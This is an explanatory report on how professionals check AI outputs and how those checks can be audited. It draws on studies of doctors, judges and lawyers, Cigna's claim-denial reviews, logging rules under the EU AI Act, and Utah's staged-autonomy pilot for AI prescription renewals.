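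Sources are easier to check than reasoning, and doctors in the CORA study had to rate whether each source supported CORA's answer. This check was useful, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But apparent support also persuaded doctors when CORA was wrong. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it.

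These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that visibly used tools, such as literature searches and clinical calculators, with the same model without tools. Three doctors reviewed outputs for 315 cases. They preferred the tool-using AI's reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They were also more willing to adopt its answers.

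But this study measured trust, not whether doctors reject wrong answers. The doctors ranked three AI answers from best to worst, so one had to come first even if all three were wrong. The AI with tools was right in 34.9% of cases. Doctors ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers first, compared with 27.4% of the wrong answers from the same model without tools. To show that visible tools improve checking, the researchers would have had to let doctors reject answers and count how many wrong ones they rejected.

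### Judges and risk scores

A judge cannot catch a wrong risk score the way a radiologist can catch a false flag, because a score of 30% could be correct whether or not the predicted event happens. Researchers instead ask whether judges make better decisions when they depart from the scores than they would by following them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large American city. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make good use of information it lacked, while the rest overreacted to striking details.

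In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing it did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. This seems to conflict with the results from the other city, but the two studies involved different algorithms, judges and measures of success. Both also had to work around not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

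Judges may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, probably because they considered young people less culpable. This leniency is an error if only risk matters, but a judge may reasonably think that a sentence should also depend on other things.

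### Why lawyers skipped a cheap check

Any lawyer can quickly look up a case, yet AI-invented material still reaches courts. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving such material in his database, and he was adding two or three a day. Many of the people responsible had no lawyer. The database can't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because it doesn't include those removed before filing.

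The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* paid a $5,000 fine in 2023. One of them said he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not realised that it could make cases up. That excuse is much weaker now, and some later penalties have been heavier:

- In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,000. One lawyer had used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues, who built a brief on it without knowing where the citations came from. Nobody at either firm checked them. The retired judge handling the dispute said that the brief had almost persuaded him.
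- In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He said he had written the drafts himself and asked ChatGPT to improve them. He did not read the result before filing it.
- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that a fine would not be enough. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

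Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two federal judges told the Senate that staff members had used AI to help draft faulty orders, which had gone out before the usual review.

These checks failed because nobody carried them out, not because they were difficult. Often, each person assumed the text was already sound. Experiments may therefore overstate how well professionals check outputs in practice, since a doctor taking part in a study is at least looking at the output.

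### What predicts a good check?

People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This suggests making outputs easier to check, for example by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it. However, the invented citations show that easy checks are not enough to ensure that professionals catch errors.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites an experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation when matching faces. The effect may vary between settings. In a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned about 7% of initially correct estimates. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors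 larger.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If checking AI outputs works in the same way, a more accurate tool will make fewer errors, but people will miss a larger share of them. Most experiments with planted errors cannot detect this effect because the errors are too common. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, whereas the lung pathology AI was wrong in about 2% of readings.

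A doctor who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked those designs least. But Guo and colleagues recount that when online volunteers, who were not judges, predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, making a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation made no clear difference to their accuracy. Writing down a first answer is still useful for researchers and hospitals because it shows when the AI changed someone's mind.

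A doctor who is unsure of the right treatment will struggle to recognise a wrong recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors without AI advice chose the best treatment for difficult sepsis cases only 47.1% of the time, as judged by five experts. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, so the doctors who gain most from AI are often the least able to check it.

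A second opinion from other models may help doctors catch errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each doctor received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with serious errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

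This is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the lights. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, because models with similar training data can make the same mistakes.

### Do doctors lose the skill they need?

If doctors practise less because an AI does part of their work, they may become worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using such a tool regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

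The drop is worrying, but the study was observational. It compared 1,443 patients treated at different times, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test how well all of them perform without it.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes warnings that students who rely on a chatbot for answers may not learn to generate diagnoses themselves. These warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys, which cannot show that this has happened. The concern is still reasonable, and a hospital could test for the problem by regularly giving doctors cases to diagnose without AI and comparing their results over time.

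## Why are checks at the point of use hard to audit?

Experiments show how well professionals catch wrong outputs while researchers are watching, but an audit has to establish what they do on ordinary working days. An auditor can find out how often the program RAPID ICH misses a bleed by running one version of it on a set of scans. But a hospital's radiologists may have thousands of its flags to check in a year, and they may check some carefully, some hurriedly and some not at all.

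### When the check is only a signature

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis codes. If the codes did not meet Cigna's criteria, the claim went to a company doctor, who could approve a denial. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records.

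PxDx seems to have been simple rule-matching, not AI, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". But the same thing could happen with any software whose outputs a person must sign. Automation bias could cause it even if management wanted a real review.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let other parts of the case go ahead. Cigna had promised in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejects Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also doubted that doctors could oversee the program in 1.2 seconds per claim. At that stage, he had to treat the patients'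 allegations as true.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. No court had decided who was right by August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

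Even if Cigna's doctors did average 1.2 seconds per claim, that would not show how carefully they reviewed any particular claim. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a batch of 500 claims has the same average, and she may have looked properly at the few that seemed odd. Many of the denials may also have been correct under Cigna's policies, whether or not anyone reviewed them.

Outsiders also depend on the records of the organisation they are examining. Three of the six patients lost the rest of their case because Cigna said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for them. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence.

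IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart is not evidence of human oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with defined authority, a rule for when to intervene, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These are better evidence than a chart, but a doctor who signs without reading could meet most of these requirements. Logs of which files each reviewer opened, and for how long, are harder to fake. The best remedy is to put some plainly wrong outputs in the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

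### Checking the wrong thing

A reviewer can check an output thoroughly and still miss facts that matter to the decision. Rucker and colleagues describe Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to cover the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". A reviewer could spend an hour confirming that the diagnosis code did not meet Cigna's criteria without learning why this patient needed the test. An audit of whether reviewers applied the criteria correctly would not detect that omission.

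The remedy is to have an expert check directly whether each decision in a random sample was right. In this case, she would read the patient's records and decide whether the treatment was necessary. Suppose she examines 200 denials that reviewers had correctly matched to the criteria, and finds that 30 of the treatments were necessary. Then about 15% of such denials are wrong, and applying the criteria more carefully would not prevent these errors.

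This costs far more than comparing codes. Appeals are a cheaper source of evidence. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed that the treatment was necessary, but appeals reveal only the errors that patients contest.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because experts are slow and expensive, but the two models may have learned the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

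Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about drug doses and 50 are wrong. A grader model that misses 10% of errors would let 5 through. But if 30 of the errors come from an outdated guideline that the grader also learned, it will probably pass all 30, plus about 2 of the other 20. An auditor who uses a third model trained on similar text to check the grader may conclude that almost nothing got through.

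It helps to use a checker with a different source of information, such as a program that looks up the maximum dose on the current drug label. Human experts should also examine a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

### The checker has a record too

The estimate of how many errors a checker misses comes from past cases, so relying on it raises the same problems as relying on the AI's own record. The checker may have done well on cases unlike the present one, or its developer may have updated it since. Koomullil's certificates for language models also depend on a record, because Lean cannot prove that a model judged the sources correctly.

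A checker's record can be easier to establish than the record of the whole system, but only under certain conditions. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and a hospital wants to show that a wrong answer gets past the checker in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need to examine 3,000 answers and find that no errors got through. Alternatively, it could show that the checker misses fewer than 2% of wrong answers, because

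5% × 2% = 0.1%

Showing that a check reliably catches errors takes only 150 wrong answers, provided the check catches them all. But finding 150 wrong answers means going through about 3,000 ordinary ones, so this saves no work unless somebody creates the errors on purpose. An expert could write 150 wrong answers fairly quickly, though the result would then apply only to errors like the ones she thought of.

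### What a log has to contain

Suppose a pharmacist approved a full dose for a patient whose kidneys were failing. If the hospital kept only the prescription, an auditor can't tell whether the AI used an old blood result, the pharmacist dismissed a warning, or the bad result arrived an hour later. Reconstructing the decision takes more:

| What to record | What it lets an auditor find out |
|---|---|
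| Input, as it was at the time | Whether the system had the right facts |
| Model version | Which test results apply to it |
| Settings, including thresholds and built-in instructions | Whether a change in these explains the output |
| Full output | What the person saw |
| Sources retrieved | Whether they supported the output |
| Result of each check | Whether a checker raised a warning |
| The person's action, its time and her reasons | Whether she accepted, changed or rejected the output, and why |

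The log should also record who changed any of these entries. In Edinburgh, investigators could not establish who had altered the dose in RadCalc. *Record-Keeping*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that builds a model, so that engineers can trace a result back to the training data.

The reasons a doctor records are the weakest evidence in a log, because a busy doctor may write "clinical judgement" every time or think of a reason afterwards. Asking her to record her own opinion before she sees the output gives better evidence, but it takes time in every case. Good logs may also matter in court, since the redraft of Rule 707 would have judges consider which records a system keeps.

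### Why asking again may give a different answer

An auditor can't fill gaps in a log just by asking the system the same question again. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answer can change from one run to the next. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable token every time, but the answers may still differ.

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on how many requests there are. A tiny difference in the result may change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

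In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

That fix works only while the same model and inputs are available. By the time of an audit, the vendor may have withdrawn the model, someone may have updated the library it searches, and the patient's record may contain new results. The surest remedy is to store the original output.

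Repeated runs still help estimate how often a system gives dangerous advice. If it does so in 3% of runs, a single run has a 97% chance of showing no dangerous advice, but 100 runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

### The EU's rules on logs

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but most of these duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, wrote into law the delay that negotiators had agreed in May. The duties now begin in December 2027 for policing and the courts, and in August 2028 for medical devices.

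Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older scan tool indefinitely without these duties applying.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes many police face searches. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input for any search that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act does not specify that a scan tool's log must contain the radiologist's decision or reasons.

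Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Under both articles, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage must also document each use in the police file.

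Keeping logs for six months is not enough for many audits. The results from the Danish scans appeared more than four years later, and one wrongful arrest in the ACLU of Florida's count took nearly five years to become public. Hospitals and police forces can keep logs longer if data protection law allows it.

The written rules for medical devices may also become weaker. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit some of the Act's duties for those products, including the provider's logging duties but not the hospital's duty to keep logs.

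### Privacy and privilege

A log detailed enough for an auditor contains information that patients and clients expect to stay private. EU data protection law, which the 2026 changes leave in place, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. A hospital that stores every input for ten years creates another copy of its patients' records, which it has to protect. A similar conflict arose in May 2025, when a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete.

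Lawyers' checks are also hard to audit because the questions a lawyer asks a research tool may reveal her strategy or what her client told her in confidence. The law usually protects such material from the other side, but she may lose that protection by showing it to an outside auditor.

One remedy is for the auditor to work inside the organisation, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only counts. A hospital can also replace names with codes, and keep full logs for a random sample of cases and shorter logs for the rest. The sample would be enough to estimate error rates, but it would probably not include a case that a patient later complains about.

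The hospital can show that nobody has altered the logs by sending an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's file. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the patients, but it will no longer match if someone changes the file.

### Outputs that disappear

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 120 are wrong. An automatic filter blocks 80, including 60 wrong ones. Doctors discard another 70, including 50 wrong ones. The remaining 850 answers go into patients' records, and only 10 of them are wrong.

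An auditor who reads the records finds an error rate of 1.2%, although the chatbot was wrong 12% of the time. The 1.2% figure is right for the chatbot, filter and doctors together, but it would badly mislead another hospital that wanted to use the chatbot without the filter. The records also leave out the 40 correct answers that the filter and the doctors rejected.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale if a doctor keeps rewording her question until she gets an answer she likes, and saves only the last answer. The EU's minimum log for face searches has a similar gap, because it doesn't have to include the input for a search that found no match. Without that input, nobody can repeat the search to check whether the system missed the right person.

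Storing every output before any filtering solves most of this problem cheaply. A hospital should then report how many outputs the system generated, how many the filter blocked, and how many the staff discarded, changed or used. Finding out whether the rejected outputs were wrong costs more, but an expert can review a sample.

### Re-review and planted errors

Auditors have several ways to test checks at work:

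| Design | Main cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the logs | Little, once the logs exist | Suspicious patterns, such as approvals within seconds |
| Have a second expert re-review random cases | Expert time | How often wrong outputs get through, including errors nobody expected |
| Plant errors | Writing them and keeping them away from patients | What share of those errors reviewers catch |
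| Hide the output in random cases | Staff lose the tool's help | How often people accept errors they would not have made alone |

The second expert should not know what the AI or the reviewer concluded. If she spends ten minutes on each of 400 accepted outputs, the audit takes about 67 hours. If she finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. When she disagrees with the reviewer, a third expert may have to decide who is right.

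Re-reviewing outputs is a slow way to measure what share of wrong outputs a reviewer misses. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about eight wrong ones. If the reviewer accepted three of those, her true miss rate could be from about 9% to 76%.

A version that takes little extra time is common in American radiology. Under RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also scores the older report. However, this covers only patients who come back, and the new scan may make an old mistake look more obvious than it was.

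Auditors can plant errors to get many more wrong outputs for testing whether people catch them. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners that the images were tests. If a hospital gave 50 doctors six planted errors each over a year and they missed 60 of the 300, it could estimate the overall miss rate at about 16% to 25%, but six errors would be far too few to judge any one doctor.

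A planted error must never affect a patient's care, so the software has to reveal it as soon as the doctor responds and block any order based on it. Planted errors also make wrong outputs more common, which may make doctors more alert. That would be good for patients, but the measured miss rate may then be lower than the rate in a department that plants no errors.

An insurer could use the same method by mixing 100 claims it clearly should pay into its queue of proposed denials. If its doctors denied nearly all of them, that would be strong evidence that they were not catching wrong denials, however many seconds they spent on each. The test would take much less work than reviewing 2.1 million pages, but it could not show what Cigna's doctors did in 2022.

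## How should the two grounds be combined for a particular decision?

Checks take time, so a hospital has to decide which outputs deserve one. A check is worth making when it saves more on average than it costs:

chance of error × harm from an error × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

The cost of a check has to include its false alarms. Suppose a check takes $5 of a doctor's time and wrongly stops 5% of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs $200 to sort out. False alarms then add an average of about $10 per output, which brings the cost of the check to about $15 per output.

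Now take a tool that recommends treatments. It is wrong 2% of the time, a wrong recommendation does $50,000 of harm, and the check catches 60% of errors. The average saving per recommendation is

0.02 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $600

That is forty times what the check costs. Another tool books follow-up appointments, errs once in 10,000 bookings and does $2,000 of harm when it errs. The same check would save

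0.0001 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $0.12

and lose almost $15 each time.

The error rate and the catch rate both come from records, so even the decision whether to check an output depends on a record-based ground. These two answers don't require precise figures, though, because the first check would pay for itself even if it caught only 2% of errors, and the second would lose money even if it caught all of them.

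A hospital can also use the rule to work out how good an AI's record must be before dropping a check. With $50,000 at stake, the $15 check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1 in 2,000. With $2,000 at stake, that happens below 1 in 80. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 6,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, and about 240 to show that it is below 1 in 80.

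A second check adds value only by catching errors that the first one missed. If it catches 60% of those errors, it saves another $240 per treatment recommendation, but it may save nothing if both checks rely on the same faulty data. The hospital can also apply the rule separately to easy and hard cases, much as selective prediction sends the least certain cases to a person. The consequences axis in the FDA's discussion paper is a rough version of the harm term.

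### Where the rule fails

Some harms have no agreed dollar value. Nobody can say what figure to put on Robert Dillon's night in jail, and a police force that wants to skip a check can pick a low one. It helps to ask how large the harm would have to be to justify the check. If the error rate is 2% and a $15 check catches 60% of errors, the check is justified if a wrongful arrest is worse than losing $1,250, which hardly anyone would dispute.

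The people harmed by a wrong decision often have no say in the calculation. An insurer pays for the review of a claim, but a wrong denial harms the patient. If the insurer counts only its own money, a wrong denial can look like a saving. Someone other than the organisation that pays for the check should therefore estimate the harm.

Rights are a different kind of limit because they apply however reliable the evidence or the system is. A defendant is entitled to a trial even if the prosecution's evidence has never been wrong before. The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role, with no exception for accurate systems.

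American law on government benefits allows some weighing of costs. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered what was at stake for the individual, how likely an error was, how much extra safeguards would help, and what they would cost the government. This test is close to the rule above. The Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability payments without a full hearing beforehand, but he could still get one afterwards, so the weighing affected only the timing of his hearing.

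### Assurance cases

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide that main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Britain began requiring such cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

A hospital might claim that using a scan tool to reorder the radiologists' queue does not dangerously delay treatment for brain bleeds. It could support the claim like this:

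| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags most bleeds at this hospital | Local validation | A new scanner or older patients |
| A radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour | Reading times | A backlog at night |
| A radiologist examines each flagged scan before anyone treats the patient | Logs and planted errors | Approvals without looking |
| The hospital retests the tool before installing an update | The contract and test results | A change the vendor doesn't disclose |

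The first claim is about the tool's record and the third is about a check at the point of use. Writing them side by side shows how much the decision depends on each. RAPID ICH missed 8 of 63 bleeds in Denmark, which matters much less if radiologists actually read every unflagged scan within an hour.

But people who write an assurance case may look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found serious errors in its safety case. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The best protection against this bias is an independent reviewer whose job is to find what would make the main claim false.

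### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple monitor watches a complex component and switches to a backup before the component does something unsafe. Engineers may be unable to prove that the component always behaves well, but they can test the monitor and backup far more thoroughly.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind. Its computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control. The complex component here is the pilot, but the same design works for an AI autopilot.

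It works because engineers can define the danger in measurable terms, a safe manoeuvre is nearly always available, and the computer has time to make it. Some medical tasks come close to meeting these conditions, such as blocking a dose above the limit on a drug's label. But blocking a drug isn't always safe, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

A monitor can't do the same job in criminal justice, because no instrument measures a suspect's innocence. It could still enforce a procedure, as when police software blocks an arrest request if a face match is the only evidence attached. An officer could get around this by attaching worthless evidence, so a person would still have to judge what is attached.

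Aviation also shows why a track record is sometimes not enough. Under certification rules, an airliner system should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers also rely on backup systems and on analysis of how each part can fail. Hospitals can do the same, and can also investigate near misses as aviation does.

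Other advantages of aviation are harder to copy. Two aircraft of the same model are much more alike than two patients. A crash is obvious, whereas a missed diagnosis or a false conviction may never be discovered. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, but detectives do not share a suspect's risk of going to jail over a wrong face match.

### Staged autonomy

A hospital can change the balance between checking outputs and trusting the system's record over time. Under staged autonomy, people first review every output, then a sample, and finally only exceptions, such as cases that the system refers to them. The system moves up a stage when it meets conditions set in advance, and moves back if its performance declines.

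Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a version with three levels. At first the AI only raises alerts, then it makes recommendations that people review, and finally it acts within narrow limits under continued supervision. They also want extra checks on the findings that would do the most harm if wrong, which follows from the rule for when to check. They don't specify how much evidence is needed before the AI moves up a level.

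A doctor who reviews every output gives each patient a point-of-use check. If she reviews only one in ten, the other nine patients depend on the system's record, which the sample helps keep up to date. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a month and five are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will miss all five in about 59% of months.

Staged autonomy suits frequent decisions whose results people can soon check. It is a poor fit for arrests based on face matches, because police rarely learn the truth about everyone they investigate, and no innocent person should have to be arrested to help show whether a system should be given more autonomy.

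### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged autonomy with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. A 2024 state law lets officials suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The service went live in January 2026.

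A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up her latest prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer her to a doctor. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement sets three phases:

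1. A doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients.
2. The AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients.
3. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Utah has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision.

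### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, all in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing doctor wanted more information instead of agreeing, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

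The 97% agreement rate is inflated. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved about 6 of the other 9. The second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so the second reviews could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

A better comparison is how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. This is encouraging, but the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors might not have noticed. Phoning a random sample of patients would test for such omissions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state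 also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

The system was also sometimes too cautious. Doctors thought 31% of its clinical referrals were unnecessary, which is at most about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. But the record the doctors had been building would then be of an earlier version, so Doctronic should at least rerun the stored cases on the new version before relying on that record.

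The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months after launch, says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

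### Is 250 enough?

If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate would probably be below 1.2%. In the earlier example, that rate is just low enough to justify dropping a $15 check when an error does $2,000 of harm. If an error did $50,000 of harm, doctors would need to review about 6,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one. The list of drugs includes both cetirizine, an allergy pill, and apixaban, a blood thinner, so one sample size can't suit them all.

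Counting each group separately is a clear improvement, because a good record with allergy pills is weak evidence of reliability with blood thinners. But groups can still be too broad. The agreement's cardiovascular class ranges from cholesterol pills to nitroglycerin for chest pain. If Utah's groups follow these classes, a group's 250 renewals could be almost entirely for the most common and safest drugs.

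Phase two reduces the risk because a doctor still reviews every renewal afterwards. The doctor may catch a mistake before a cholesterol pill does harm, but perhaps not before a blood thinner does.

### Critics and conditions for moving back

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because otherwise people may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also expressed concern and asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

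The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address what happens when the reviews before dispensing stop. A better reply to the board, found in Doctronic's proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may improve on ordinary practice, though only a comparison of patients' outcomes could show whether they do.

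ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. Some experts think the software needs FDA oversight, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. The state now consults outside clinicians and a working group from the medical board about new proposals.

Each renewal carries a doctor's name, but this is weak evidence that a doctor checked it. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI authorised, though patients can still sue.

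Utah has approved other pilots, including three in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. In one renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, the AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. These "hard stops" only partly resemble runtime assurance, because a short program can reliably reject a drug that is not on the list, but recognising mania in a conversation is itself a difficult task for an AI.

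The state has set stricter requirements for pilots in which AI assesses new conditions, such as mild acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance to the next stage, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event sends it back to full review.

Doctronic's agreement names similar measures but sets no pass marks, and it relies on the state's general power to change or end the pilot for any move back. Pass marks would make it harder to excuse a disappointing result, but they need careful wording. With a 95% pass mark, Doctronic would fail if the measure were the first doctors' agreement rate (91%) but pass if approval by either doctor counted (97%).
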